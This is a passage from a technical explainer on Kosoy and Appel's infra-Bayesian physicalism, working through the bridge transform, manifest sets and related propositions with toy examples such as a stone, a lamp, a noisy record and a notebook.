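The left side is the smaller set, so it is the more informative belief. Mixing can therefore erase a link between a record and a program but not create one. The inclusion holds because reassigning, deleting and forgetting are all linear, so applying them to a mixture of a member of Br(Θ₁) and a member of Br(Θ₂) gives the same mixture of a member of Θ₁ and a member of Θ₂.

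The mixture resembles the record with a fair coin, since both have a 50% chance of reversal and both give "unrealized" an ultraprobability of 1. However, the mixture is a larger belief. With the fair coin, the record reads 0 with probability 0.5 under any full distribution in the belief. The mixture also contains the distribution with half its weight on (0, 0) from Θ₁ and half on (1, 0) from Θ₂, under which the record always reads 0. In that distribution, the output is 0 when the record is a copy and 1 when it is a reversal, so the output depends on the coin. The mixture allows this because we choose a member of Θ₁ and a member of Θ₂ separately, so the two can disagree about the output. The belief with the fair coin excludes such distributions because its coin is independent of the output.

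### Recording the coin as well

Suppose now that the physical state includes the coin, so that there are four states.

| Coin | Record | Only compatible output |
|---|---|---|
| copy | 0 | 0 |
| copy | 1 | 1 |
| reverse | 0 | 1 |
| reverse | 1 | 0 |

Each state is compatible with exactly one output, so by Proposition 2.7 α has a single member and the program is certainly realized. The coin and the record together fix the output, though neither does alone, and the transform depends on the whole physical state. With the independent coin, the two outputs never lead to the same state, so the same holds at any q.

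This also separates two machines that have the same odds of producing a wrong record. One flips the bit with probability 0.1, and the other, with probability 0.2, replaces it with a fair coin toss. When Φ contains only the final record, the ultraprobability of "unrealized" is 0.2 for both. When Φ also contains what the machine did, the ultraprobability falls to 0 for the flipping machine, because we can undo a known flip, but stays at 0.2 for the replacing machine, because the coin toss carries no information about the original bit.

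Proposition 2.13 generalizes the four-state case. If Θ₁ and Θ₂ have no physical states in common, the two sides of Proposition 2.12 are equal, so it doesn't matter whether we mix or transform first. Proposition 2.12 gives one direction. For the other, we take a member of the transform of the mixture, keep only the weight on the physical states of Θ₁, and divide by p. Reassignments change y but never move weight from one physical state to another, so we can test this part against Θ₁ alone. In the inequality of Lemma 1, we choose a function g that is 0 on the states of Θ₂. The right-hand side is then p times the worst-case expectation of g under Θ₁, and dividing by p gives the condition for membership in Br(Θ₁).

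### A prior over hypotheses

An agent has many hypotheses, and each may describe the physical world in its own vocabulary. Suppose that the agent gives hypothesis Θᵢ the prior probability ζ(i). Definition 1.2 specifies the transform of the whole prior:

Br(ζ ⋉ Θ) = Σᵢ ζ(i) · pr Br(Θᵢ).

The symbol ζ ⋉ Θ stands for the prior together with its hypotheses, and pr here drops the physical state x. We transform each hypothesis, drop its physical states, and average the resulting beliefs about pairs (y, α). All the hypotheses share these pairs because they share Γ.

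For instance, let an agent consider a perfect record, the lamp and a stone.

| Hypothesis | Prior probability | Ultraprobability of "unrealized" | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect record | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Lamp | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.21 |
| Stone | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Whole prior | 1.0 | | 0.41 |

The products simply add up, because we choose a member from each transformed hypothesis separately and can therefore maximize each term on its own.

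Whether averaging first works depends on how we do it. The hypotheses can't be averaged as they stand, since "lit" isn't a state of the stone. If we dropped the physical states, each of the three would reduce to total uncertainty about the output, and "unrealized" would have ultraprobability 1 for the whole prior. If we translated the hypotheses into a shared vocabulary, the translation could merge states that different hypotheses use differently, and the link to the program could disappear, as it did for Θ₁ and Θ₂. We could also put all the states into one large set, keeping those of different hypotheses distinct. By Proposition 2.13, this gives the same result as Definition 1.2, and Kosoy and Appel present this agreement as support for the definition.

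The average also keeps the closure property by which an agent can't be sure of a program's output unless something physical determines it. Proposition 7 of *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* shows this for finite mixtures, again because the operations are linear.

Kosoy and Appel leave open which prior to use. Kosoy told Filan that it should favor simple hypotheses and could be adapted from the Solomonoff prior, which weights hypotheses by the length of the shortest programs that generate them. The adapted version would use programs that can consult an oracle, an outside source of answers, and the oracle would supply the Knightian uncertainty. The prior needn't favor any particular link between programs and physics, since the agent can learn from evidence which links hold.

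### Small changes in belief

The values in the table for the noisy record change continuously with q, and the ultraprobability of "unrealized" falls to 0 as q does. More generally, Proposition 2.17 shows that Br(Θ) is a continuous function of Θ when Γ and Φ are finite.

To define continuity, Kosoy and Appel measure the distance between two beliefs as the largest difference between the worst-case losses they give to the same loss function, over all loss functions with values between 0 and 1. The belief about a record with flip probability q is at distance q from the belief about a perfect record, and a loss of 1 on a mismatch and 0 otherwise attains this distance. The ultraprobability of "unrealized" rises from 0 to 2q, so when q is small, both the belief and its transform change only slightly.

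The proof rewrites the transform as a chain of simpler operations.

1. Collect all contributions on triples with y in α that become members of Θ when we forget α.
2. Undo the deletion, by also allowing any weight on triples where y is not in α.
3. For each reassignment, collect the contributions that it sends into the resulting set.
4. Intersect these sets over all reassignments.
5. Restrict to triples where y is in α.

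Each operation is continuous, so the whole chain is too. The intersection needs the most care, because intersecting convex sets isn't continuous in general. For example, two identical line segments starting at the origin overlap completely, but if one is rotated even slightly, they share only the origin.

Ultracontributions avoid this because they are downward closed. Suppose two beliefs each change by at most ε, and a contribution belonged to both before the change. Subtracting ε from its weight at every point, stopping at zero, gives a contribution that lies below some member of each changed belief, so it belongs to both. This new contribution differs from the original by at most ε times the number of points.

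That last factor is why the argument needs finite sets. Three one-bit programs and two physical states already give 8 × 256 × 2 = 4,096 triples, and with infinitely many points the bound is useless.

Continuity fails when Φ is the interval [0, 1], for example the position of a needle on a continuous dial. Suppose the needle points to 0 if the output is 0 and to 1/n if the output is 1. For every n, the two positions differ, their total variation distance is 1, and "unrealized" has ultraprobability 0. As n grows, the positions converge, and so do the beliefs under the natural notion of distance on the dial. But in the limit the needle points to 0 either way, and "unrealized" has ultraprobability 1. This jump occurs because the transform depends on whether the two positions differ, not on how far apart they are.

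Kosoy and Appel expect a weaker property, Scott continuity, to still hold in the infinite case. It concerns sequences of beliefs in which each is at least as informative as the one before. The needle's positions don't form such a sequence, because the belief for one n isn't contained in the belief for another.

When the needle trembles, the ultraprobability of "unrealized" changes gradually with the shift between the two outputs' readings. For example, the dial could have 100 marks, and the needle could settle with equal probability on any of ten neighboring marks, starting from mark 1 if the output is 0 and from mark 3 if the output is 1. Eight marks are common to both cases, so "unrealized" has ultraprobability 0.8. If the second group starts at mark 2, the ultraprobability is 0.9, and if it starts at mark 1, it is 1. With a steady needle on the same dial, it is 0 for any shift, however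 small, and 1 for no shift.

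## A program whose output is already believed

The examples of the stone, the lamp and the noisy record all assumed a belief that left the program's output completely open. An ordinary Bayesian would instead assign probabilities to the possible outputs. A reader of Kosoy and Appel's article asked whether ordinary probability theory could replace sets of contributions. Kosoy replied that the bridge transform degenerates on Bayesian hypotheses, and more or less every program is always running.

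The simplest case is one program with output 0 or 1, fair odds, and a physical world consisting of a stone. Θ then consists of the distribution with 0.5 on each output, together with all smaller contributions. When the output was open, the transform allowed the possibility that nothing in the stone's world runs the program. The table shows an attempt to get the same result with fair odds. It omits the stone, which is the same in every triple.

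| Contribution | After the reassignment "always 0" | Does Θ allow it? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 on (0, {0, 1}) and 0.5 on (1, {0, 1}) | 1 on output 0 | no |
| 0.5 on (0, {0}) and 0.5 on (1, {1}) | 0.5 on output 0 | yes |
| 0.25 on (0, {0, 1}) and 0.25 on (1, {0, 1}) | 0.5 on output 0 | yes |

The first row is the natural description of a fair program that nothing runs. It fails because "always 0" moves all the weight to output 0, and an agent with fair odds doesn't regard a certain 0 as possible. The second row passes all four tests, but in it the program runs. The third row also passes all four, but only by giving up half its weight.

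### The proof for any single distribution

Let μ be any probability distribution on pairs (y, x), and let Θ contain μ and everything smaller. Let θ be a contribution in Br(Θ), and let M(α, x) be the total weight that θ gives to triples with manifest set α and physical state x, summed over all y.

The constant reassignments again give the bound from Lemma 1, in which the ultraprobability of (y′, x) is now μ(y′, x):

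Σ M(α, x) over all α that contain y′ ≤ μ(y′, x).

We get one such inequality for each y′ and each x, and we add them all up. A manifest set with three members appears in three of the inequalities for its x, and in general α appears as many times as it has members, |α|. The right-hand sides add up to 1, because μ is a probability distribution. Hence

Σ |α| · M(α, x) ≤ 1, summed over all α and x.

Suppose θ has full weight, so the M(α, x) add up to 1. Since |α| is at least 1, the inequality can hold only if all the weight is on manifest sets with a single member. Such a set must be {y}, which means the physical world fixes the output of every program. The identity reassignment also forces the weight on (y, {y}, x) to equal μ(y, x). So Br(Θ) contains exactly one full probability distribution, and under it the universe runs every program in Γ's list, whatever the physical world is like.

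If a contribution θ has total weight 1 − ε, the same inequality lets it put at most ε on manifest sets with two or more members. For a particular α and x, the limit is the smallest μ(y, x) among the members y of α. We can reach this limit by putting that much weight on a single triple (y, α, x), because every reassignment then either deletes the weight or moves it to a pair whose probability under μ is at least as large. For the fair bit the limit is 1/2, which is therefore the ultraprobability that the program is unrealized. With ten independent fair one-bit programs and a stone, Γ has 1,024 members, and the possibility that the stone fixes nothing about any of the programs has ultraprobability 1/1,024.

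The next table compares an open output with fair odds in three worlds. The lamp has the same odds as before.

| World | "Unrealized" when the output is open: ultraprobability | "Unrealized" at fair odds: ultraprobability | "Unrealized" at fair odds: largest probability in a full distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stone | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Lamp | 0.7 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Perfect record | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With an open output, full distributions reach the figures in the first column too. At fair odds they can't tell the three worlds apart.

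The middle column justifies Kosoy's "more or less", though how much the qualification matters depends on the losses. Suppose the agent loses 10 if nothing runs the program and 6 if something does. With the stone and an open output, the worst case is 10. At fair odds, a contribution that leaves the program unrealized has a weight of at most 0.5 and so an expected loss of at most 5, while the full distribution gives 6. The worst case is then 6, the same as if the program were certain to run. The unrealized case would change this result only if its loss were more than twice the loss when something runs the program.

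### Why the uncertainty has to be Knightian

A belief such as "the output is 1 with a probability between 0.2 and 0.6" falls between fair odds and complete ignorance. For a stone, the reassignment "always 0" limits the weight on manifest sets containing 0 to 0.8, and "always 1" limits the weight on those containing 1 to 0.6. The set {0, 1} counts toward both limits, so a full distribution gives it at most 0.8 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.4. Weights of 0.4 on {0, 1}, 0.4 on {0} and 0.2 on {1} achieve this maximum. In general, if the probability lies between a and b, a full distribution can give at most b − a to "unrealized", so the program can fail to run only to the extent that the agent's uncertainty is Knightian.

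Kosoy's example is the question of whether the universe is running 2+2. The answer is always yes, even for a stone world. Whoever asks already knows that the output is 4, so a and b coincide. Even a contribution with missing weight cannot leave the program unrealized, because no contribution in the belief gives any weight to a universe in which 2+2 is 5. To get an informative answer, we have to set aside what we know about arithmetic and use a belief that leaves the output open, as an agent's starting belief can.

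The same goes for an agent's own actions, because supposing an action discards weight just as supposing an output does. Say the agent is 90% sure that it will turn left, for a loss of 4, and gives 10% to turning right, for a loss of 10. Supposing "left" yields an expected loss of 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, and supposing "right" yields 0.1 × 10 = 1. The agent turns right, but the expected loss is lower only because it thought that action unlikely. If it had been certain of turning left, supposing "right" would have left no weight and a loss of zero. Infra-Bayesians call such an impossible branch Nirvana, and Kosoy's reply to the reader was that under a Bayesian hypothesis most policies lead there. An agent with Knightian uncertainty about its own action compares 4 with 10 and turns left.

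### Do manifest facts depend on who is asking?

If a program counts as running whenever the agent knows its output, then the transform seems to describe the agent as much as the world. Kosoy and Appel raise this worry themselves.

Suppose Ann and Ben each have a hypothesis about the same stone. Ann has divided 91 by 7 and knows that 91 isn't prime, while Ben has never thought about it. Ben's belief leaves open whether anything in the stone's world runs the program q, which tests whether 91 is prime. Ann's belief excludes every universe in which 91 is prime. Since all members of a manifest set must fit the physical state, her manifest sets exclude those universes too, and q is realized. In general, if Θ gives weight only to universes in which some fact F holds, then F is physically manifest in every physical state. This resembles the complaint that the hypothesis hides the mapping between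 matter and programs, but here the hypothesis needn't link the stone to anything.

Kosoy and Appel answer that the agent is part of the physical universe. Once Ann has learned F, her brain state is a physical record of F, so F really is manifest. They add that another agent who knows that Ann is a rational physicalist must agree that if she learns the hypothesis, F is manifest. They conclude that manifestness may be objective in some sense after all.

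We can test the answer by including Ann in Ben's physical states. Let Φ contain "Ann believes that 91 is prime" and "Ann believes that 91 isn't prime". If Ben trusts her division completely, this is the world that copies the output. Under the bridge transform of his belief, q is certainly realized, although he still doesn't know the result. So Ann and Ben agree that the world runs q, and they seemed to differ only because the hypothesis about the stone left Ann out. The answer therefore works for knowledge that somebody gained by calculating.

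The argument doesn't work for every belief. If Ann had guessed that 91 isn't prime, her brain would be in the same state even if 91 were prime, so it wouldn't record q's output. Ben, who knows that she guessed, would have no reason to think anything runs q, though Ann's own belief would still make q manifest. If instead she calculates but gets such questions wrong 10% of the time, whatever the right answer, then "unrealized" has ultraprobability 0.2 for Ben and 0 for an overconfident Ann. Her belief is a physical fact in all these cases, but it records F only if she would have believed something else had F been false. Kosoy and Appel's argument relies on the words "learned" and "rational" to guarantee this.

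Ann's hypothesis also covers physical states in which she never did the division. F is manifest in those states too, although they contain no record that could explain why.

The problem is smaller because of how the agent is designed. Kosoy told Filan that the formalism is updateless, which means that the agent chooses a whole policy in advance and doesn't change its prior as evidence comes in. What Ann learns during her life would then appear as records in the physical states, and Θ itself would stay open about 91. Only facts that a hypothesis asserts from the outset would be manifest by assumption. Two agents whose hypotheses assume different arithmetical facts could still disagree about which computations run in a stone world, so I think updatelessness is a good answer only for learned facts.

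A proof that physicalist agents must agree would settle the question, but Kosoy and Appel list such agreement theorems among the directions they don't yet know how to approach. The model is Aumann's *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), which proves that if two people have the same prior, and their probabilities for an event are common knowledge, then those probabilities are equal. Common knowledge means that both know them, each knows that the other knows, and so on without end. Kosoy conjectured to Filan that a version of the theorem holds for physicalists. The original needs a shared prior, and agents that describe the world from their own vantage points don't really share one. Physicalist agents could, because they give themselves no special place. Agreement matters in practice to Kosoy and Appel because an AI and its user who disagree about which programs run would pursue different ends even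 with the same loss function.

Agreement survives in a weaker form when beliefs are sets of probability distributions. *Common p-Belief with Plausibility Measures* (Pacuit, 2025) lists imprecise probabilities among the settings to which others have extended Aumann's result, and *Agreeing to Disagree with Multiple Priors* (Carvajal and Correia-da-Silva, 2010) gives conditions for it. Suppose two people each have a closed and connected set of priors, the two sets have a member in common, and each person updates every prior in their set by Bayes' rule. If the resulting sets of probabilities for an event are common knowledge, they must overlap.

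One of their examples shows that connectedness matters. There are four states, and both people hold the same two priors: one splits its weight evenly between states 1 and 3, the other between states 2 and 4. The first person learns whether the state is among the first two or the last two, and the second person learns nothing. For the event "state 2 or 3", the first person's probabilities are 0 and 1, while the second person's is 1/2 under both priors. Ultracontributions are convex, so one that contained both priors would also contain their mixtures, and the first person's set of probabilities would become the whole interval from 0 to 1.

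The update rule is a harder obstacle. Carvajal and Correia-da-Silva also consider people who keep only the priors that made their evidence most likely. Two such people can share a convex set of priors and still assign probabilities of 2/3 and 1 to the same event, even when both figures are common knowledge. An infra-Bayesian agent does something in between. It keeps every prior but scales each one down by the probability that prior gave to the evidence, and neither result covers that case.

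Overlap is also too weak to settle whether manifestness is objective. Ann's probability that 91 is prime is 0, and Ben's can be anything from 0 to 1, so their sets overlap at 0. Yet for the stone, Ann is certain that q is realized and Ben isn't. A theorem that settled the question would have to compare their beliefs about manifest sets after the transform, and nobody has stated such a theorem.

### Programs that never halt

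Some programs never halt, so they have no output. For example, let r search for two even numbers with an odd sum, and output 0 or 1 depending on which number of the first such pair is larger. A computational universe still assigns an output to r, which we can read as the claim that if r halts, this is its output. Kosoy told Filan that she and Appel worried about such programs at first, but then found that they didn't need to change anything.

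Under the transform, then, an agent can't be sure that r is realized even while watching a computer run it, because the computer's history is the same whichever output a universe assigns to r. But a program that runs r for 1,000 steps and then outputs the contents of r's memory does halt. The computer's history depends on that output, so the agent can be sure that this second program is realized, if the program is on the agent's list.

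An agent that gave probability 1/2 to each output of r would be in the same position as in the fair-bit example, where the only full distribution has the program running. With most programs, the agent could fix this by finding out the output and correcting its odds, but it could never do so with r.

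## Two programs and a record that depends on both

In every world so far, each physical trace depended on a single program. Let u output 1 if the number of primes below 100 is odd and 0 if it is even, and let v do the same for the primes below 110. Suppose somebody tests only the numbers from 100 to 109 and finds that four of them, 101, 103, 107 and 109, are prime. Four is even, so u and v have the same output, and the tester writes "same" in a notebook without having counted the primes below 100. If the number of primes from 100 to 109 had been odd, the entry would have been "differ".

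Γ again has four members, written with u's output first. The physical states are the two possible entries, "same" and "differ". The agent knows only that the entry is correct, so "same" is compatible with 00 and 11, and "differ" with 01 and 10. By the rule for beliefs without probabilities, α can be any set that contains y and has only universes compatible with the entry. This leaves 8 of the 64 triples, and the largest manifest sets are {00, 11} and {01, 10}.

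Neither program is realized in these sets, but whether their outputs are equal is a physical fact. The statement "u is unrealized" has ultraprobability 1, as it would with a stone, while "the physical world leaves open whether the outputs are equal" has ultraprobability 0.

The informal test that Kosoy described to Filan gives the same answer. Whether we suppose that u outputs 0 or 1, the notebook could have either entry, because v's output is not fixed, so the two cases look alike. But the entry if the outputs are equal is always different from the entry if they differ.

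### A lamp that lights only for two ones

If the record is a lamp instead of a notebook, and the lamp lights exactly when both programs output 1, then a lit lamp is compatible only with 11, so both programs are realized. A dark lamp is compatible with 00, 01 and 10, and the largest manifest set contains all three. Neither program is realized in that case, and the only physical fact about them is that they don't both output 1.

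We can also treat u and v as a single program c with four possible outputs. The lit lamp realizes c fully. The dark lamp excludes one output and leaves three, so it realizes c partly, as the broken calculator display did for 7×9.

Under the largest manifest sets, u is realized exactly when c outputs 11. Proposition 4 of *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* shows that the physical world must then determine whether c outputs 11. The proof uses the closure property, by which any universe in α could be the correct one. If α contained both 11 and another universe, either could be correct while α stayed the same. But α determines whether u is realized, so that couldn't depend on whether c outputs 11.

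The article adds that when one program's output determines whether another program runs, the first must be fully realized if it has only two possible outputs, but may be only partly realized if it has more. The lamp is an example with more than two. In an example with two, a machine runs u, stops if the output is 0, and otherwise runs v, logging every step. The largest manifest sets are {00, 01}, {10} and {11}. u is realized in all three sets, but v is realized only in {10} and {11}, where u outputs 1.

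The same article uses partial realization to address "mindcrime", the harm an agent might do by simulating a suffering person in detail while it reasons. In its example, a straight man who dislikes getting wet can conclude that being kissed by a man in a thunderstorm would be unpleasant, although nothing has computed his exact reaction. The manifest set then excludes the pleasant reactions and leaves many unpleasant ones open. An agent that wants to avoid running the full computation can stop there. The article concedes that such caution could keep an agent from learning, and suggests that the agent might ignore the harm when the simulation runs on one trusted computer. The agent's loss function still has to specify how much narrowing of the manifest set counts as harm.

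### Why a list of running programs isn't enough

A list of realized programs and their outputs completely describes a manifest set α only if α contains exactly the universes that agree with the list. With two one-bit programs there are nine such sets: one for the empty list, four for lists with one program and four for lists with both. Γ has 15 non-empty subsets, and lists can't completely describe the other six, which are {00, 11}, {01, 10} and the four sets with three members. With three one-bit programs, lists describe 27 of 255 non-empty subsets, and with four they describe 81 of 65,535.

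Kosoy and Appel call the link between programs in a set such as {00, 11} "entanglement", the word Kosoy also uses for a link between a program and physics. They say that talking only about which programs are realized is imprecise, because α may contain partial realization or entanglement.

The imprecision matters when we combine records. Under the largest manifest sets, the list is empty for the stone, the notebook and the dark lamp. We now add a second record, which copies v's output, to each of the three.

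| World | Largest α before | After a record of v = 0 | After a record of v = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stone | {00, 01, 10, 11} | {00, 10} | {01, 11} |
| Notebook reads "same" | {00, 11} | {00} | {11} |
| Lamp is dark | {00, 01, 10} | {00, 10} | {01} |

The new record always realizes v. It also realizes u in the notebook's world, doesn't in the stone's world, and does in the dark lamp's world only if v outputs 1. We couldn't have predicted this from the lists of running programs, which were empty in all three worlds, but we can work it out from the manifest sets by removing the universes that disagree with the new record. So "which programs are running" is shorthand for which facts about the programs' outputs the physical world fixes.

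### Supposing a mathematical fact before or after the transform

Suppose the agent adopts the fact that v outputs 1, which is true because there are 29 primes below 110. Let F = {01, 11} be the set of universes in which it holds. The agent could restrict its joint belief to F and then apply the bridge transform. It could also transform first and restrict the result. Proposition 2.14 says that the two orders agree, provided the second also trims each manifest set to F:

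Br(Θ ∩ ⊤_F) = trim_F (Br(Θ) ∩ ⊤_F).

Intersecting with ⊤_F keeps only the contributions that put no weight on computational universes outside F, and trim_F replaces each α with α ∩ F. The table follows the second order for the notebook, starting from the largest manifest sets.

| y | α | Is y in F? | α after trimming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | {00, 11} | no | dropped |
| 11 | {00, 11} | yes | {11} |
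| 01 | {01, 10} | yes | {01} |
| 10 | {01, 10} | no | dropped |

In the first order, the restriction leaves only the pairs (11, same) and (01, differ). Each entry is then compatible with one universe, so the transform also gives {11} and {01}. Without trimming, α would still contain 00 or 10, which the agent has excluded.

Adopting a fact about v has therefore made u realized. As with Ann's hypothesis about the stone, u is realized by assumption unless the physical states include a trace of how the agent learned v's output.

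Kosoy and Appel prove the equality in two directions. The first starts with a member of Br(Θ), keeps only its weight on F, and replaces each manifest set α with α ∩ F. Since y is in both F and α, it is in α ∩ F. After any reassignment s, requiring the new value to lie in α ∩ F removes the weight that α alone would have removed, plus any weight that s moved out of F. The remaining weight is the part inside F of a member of Θ, so it belongs to Θ ∩ ⊤_F.

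Conversely, any member of Br(Θ ∩ ⊤_F) is also in Br(Θ), because anything that passes the tests against a smaller belief also passes them against a larger one. Its manifest sets already lie inside F, since every member of α must be compatible with the physical state, so trimming leaves them unchanged.

By the second part of the proposition, if a belief excludes every universe outside F, we can delete those universes from Γ without changing the transform. The smaller Γ has fewer reassignments to test, 4 instead of 256 in this example, but the lost tests are redundant. A reassignment that sends some weight outside F merely deletes that weight, because α lies inside F. The result is smaller than if the reassignment had kept the weight inside F. Since Θ is downward closed, it contains the smaller result whenever it contains the larger one.

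### A third program that depends on the first two

Suppose that d outputs 1 if the outputs of u and v differ and 0 if they match, and that the hypothesis includes this relation. Γ now has eight universes, written with d's output last, but the hypothesis allows only 000, 011, 101 and 110. We can drop the other four by the second part of Proposition 2.14. The remaining universes correspond one to one with 00, 01, 10 and 11.

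Proposition 2.15 generalizes this to any programs whose outputs, under the hypothesis, are a function of the other programs' outputs. We can leave these programs out, apply the bridge transform, and then add their outputs to y and to every member of α. Here this reduces the number of reassignments from 8⁸ = 16,777,216 to 256.

For the notebook, {00, 11} becomes {000, 110} and {01, 10} becomes {011, 101}. In each set, d has the same output in both members, so its output is also constant within any subset. Therefore d is certainly realized, although u and v may not be.

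Suppose d's code counts the primes below 100, counts those below 110 and compares the two results. The notebook realizes d even though the tester did none of this, because the transform distinguishes programs only by their outputs. Likewise, if a hypothesis includes the fact that a slow program and a fast one always give the same output, a record of the fast one's output realizes both. If the function is constant, the dependent program is realized even in a stone's world, as in Kosoy's example of 2+2.

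This works only if the hypothesis includes the relation. If the hypothesis left d's output open, "same" would be compatible with 000, 001, 110 and 111, and d could be unrealized.

Adding d also makes the list of realized programs exact for the notebook. Among the four allowed universes, {000, 110} consists of those in which d outputs 0, so "d is realized with output 0" describes it completely. We could do this for every manifest set by adding a program for each of the 16 ways to compute one bit from two. One of these programs outputs 1 exactly on the members of α, so the list would determine α. But the subset α records the same information more simply than a list with a program for every fact.

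### Treating a program as mathematics, as physics or not at all

Proposition 2.16 compares three ways an agent interested only in u can handle v. In the notebook's world, they work as follows.

- **v as mathematics.** Apply the transform to both programs, then fill in v's output. If y is 11 and α is {00, 11}, only 11 has the right output for v, so u's manifest set is {1}. The other triples also leave a single output for u.
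- **v as physics.** Let Γ contain only u's outputs, and let a physical state consist of the notebook's entry and v's output. "Same, v = 0" is compatible only with u = 0, and "differ, v = 0" only with u = 1. With v = 1 it is the other way around. Each state fixes u's output, so u is certainly realized.
- **v ignored.** Drop v from the joint belief before the transform. Either entry is now compatible with either output of u, so α = {0, 1} is allowed and u may be unrealized.

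The full manifest set contains the pairs of outputs that fit the notebook, while the set for u contains the outputs of u that fit once v's output is given. When we treat v as mathematics, u is realized because v's output is filled in, although u could be unrealized under the set {00, 11}.

Write Γ₀ for u's possible outputs and Γ₁ for v's. The subscript on Br indicates which outputs the reassignments can change. The proposition is

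fill Br_{Γ₀×Γ₁}(Θ) ⊆ pr Br_{Γ₀}(Θ) ⊆ Br_{Γ₀}(pr Θ),

where "fill" replaces α with the set of u's outputs that occur in α together with the actual output of v, and pr drops v. Treating v as mathematics is thus at least as informative as treating it as physics, which is at least as informative as ignoring it.

To prove the left inclusion, Kosoy and Appel take a contribution in the transform for both programs, fill in v's output in each manifest set, and keep v's output as part of the physical state. They then show that the result belongs to Br_{Γ₀}(Θ). The membership condition holds because u's output is in the filled-in set exactly when the pair of outputs is in α. For the reassignment condition, any reassignment of u's output extends to a reassignment of both outputs that leaves v's unchanged. Both reassignments delete the same weight, and the original contribution already satisfies the condition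 for the extended one. Dropping v then gives the inclusion.

The right-hand inclusion is simpler to prove. Reassigning u and deleting weight don't change v's output, so we can drop v before or after these steps and get the same result. If the result with v belongs to Θ, the result without v belongs to pr Θ. Kosoy and Appel obtain this inclusion as a special case of Proposition 2.10, which is about less detailed descriptions of the physical world.

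In the notebook's world, treating v as mathematics and treating it as physics give the same belief about u. The proof uses only the 4 reassignments that change u alone. In other worlds the two beliefs can differ, because the transform for both programs has 256 reassignments, and some of these make u's output depend on v's.

Suppose there is no notebook, u is open, and v has fair odds whatever u outputs. The table compares this world with the notebook's.

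| Treatment of v | Notebook: ultraprobability that u is unrealized | No notebook, v at fair odds: ultraprobability that u is unrealized |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0 | 0.5 |
| Physics | 0 | 1 |
| Ignored | 1 | 1 |

Without the notebook, the natural description of a world that doesn't run u has u = 0, α = {0, 1} and v split evenly. If v is physics, reassignments can only replace this with u = 1 and v split evenly, which the agent's belief allows. If v is mathematics, one reassignment sets u's output equal to v's, which puts half the weight on 00 and half on 11. The agent's belief excludes this, because v has fair odds whatever u outputs. It allows at most 0.5 in total on 00 and 11, so at most half the weight can go to cases where u is unrealized. Putting 0.5 on the single triple with y = 00 and α = {00, 01, 10, 11}, leaving out the physical state, reaches this limit. The fair odds about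 v therefore limit the weight on u not running, even though the agent has no information about u.

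## One world described coarsely and in detail

A sealed computer runs a program that outputs 0 or 1, and a small display inside the case shows the output. Two hypotheses can describe this machine correctly at different levels of detail. The first has only one physical state, "warm box", which is how the computer appears from the outside. This hypothesis has the same form as the one about the stone, so the program may be unrealized. The second includes the digit on the display in its physical states. It has the form of the copying world, so the program is certainly realized.

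Other descriptions fall between these two. Suppose that the program takes longer to output 1, so the case tends to be warmer.

| | 40 °C | 41 °C | 42 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odds if the output is 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Odds if the output is 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

If the agent knows these odds but knows nothing about the program's output, the ultraprobability that the program is unrealized is the overlap of the two rows. The overlap depends on how finely the physical states divide the temperature.

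| Physical states | Overlap | Ultraprobability of "unrealized" |
|---|---|---|
| Warm box | 1 | 1 |
| Below 41 °C; 41 °C or above | 0.2 + 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 40 °C; 41 °C; 42 °C | 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Temperature and displayed digit | 0 | 0 |

The rough thermometer in the second row reveals less than the finer one because it gives the same reading for 41 °C, which is more likely with output 0, and 42 °C, which is more likely with output 1.

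### More detail can only narrow the answer

The figures in the last column fall as the description becomes more detailed, and Proposition 2.10 shows that they can never rise. Let Θ be the detailed joint belief, and let "merge" be the pushforward that replaces each detailed state with the coarse state it belongs to. Then

merge Br(Θ) ⊆ Br(merge Θ).

On the left, we transform the detailed belief and then forget the detail, while on the right we forget the detail first and then transform. For the computer with the display, the left side is total uncertainty on the triples (0, {0}, warm box) and (1, {1}, warm box). The right side also allows (0, {0, 1}, warm box) and (1, {0, 1}, warm box). Because the left set is contained in the right one, the left side gives every event an ultraprobability no larger than the right side does.

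The proof is the same as the one for ignoring v in the notebook's world. Merging, like dropping v, changes only x, so merging before reassigning and deleting gives the same result as merging after.

Proposition 2.10 compares two beliefs that agree about everything the coarse description covers. If the agent adds the displayed digit to the physical states without knowing whether anything connects the display to the processor, Θ is total uncertainty on all four pairs of output and digit. Each digit is then compatible with either output, so "unrealized" still has ultraprobability 1.

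If the agent opens the case and finds a working cable, only the two matching pairs remain, and the ultraprobability falls to 0. This is an example of Proposition 2.9, which is about a narrower belief in an unchanged vocabulary:

if Θ₁ ⊆ Θ₂, then Br(Θ₁) ⊆ Br(Θ₂).

The proof of Proposition 2.14 already relied on this fact. If the agent knows that the display is wrong at most 30% of the time, "unrealized" has ultraprobability 0.6. Lowering that bound to 10% reduces the ultraprobability to 0.2, without the agent becoming certain of anything.

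Kosoy and Appel point out that more programs count as realized whenever the agent learns something about mathematics or physics, or moves to a more detailed set of states. The two propositions imply that a program that is certainly realized stays so under every such refinement, but one that is possibly unrealized may become certainly realized.

### Detail that depends on the program only through the coarse state

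Suppose a fair coin lying on the box replaces the display as the extra detail. There are now two physical states, "warm box, heads" and "warm box, tails". Each has probability 0.5 whatever the program outputs, so "unrealized" still has an ultraprobability of 1.

Proposition 2.11 covers all such cases. Let "fill" be an operation that adds detail to each coarse state using a belief that depends on that state alone. Merging must undo filling, so the detail can't alter the coarse state. Then

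pr Br(fill Θ) = pr Br(Θ),

where pr drops the physical states. Kosoy and Appel's informal reason is that once we have the coarse state, we can sample the detail without evaluating any more programs.

The detail can be closely related to the program's output without changing the ultraprobability of "unrealized", as long as it depends on the output only through the coarse state. For example, this ultraprobability is 0.2 for the one-bit record that is wrong 10% of the time. Adding two blurred photographs of the record leaves it at 0.2, because the photographs usually show the program's output but depend on it only through the record. Two more records with independent errors would lower it to 0.056, because they carry information about the output that the first record lacks.

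Even if the agent is totally uncertain about the coin, the program may still be unrealized. The agent's belief then includes a distribution in which heads always accompanies output 1, but it also includes distributions with no such link.

The belief about programs stays the same, but the belief about the coin depends on when we add the coin and whether we include its odds.

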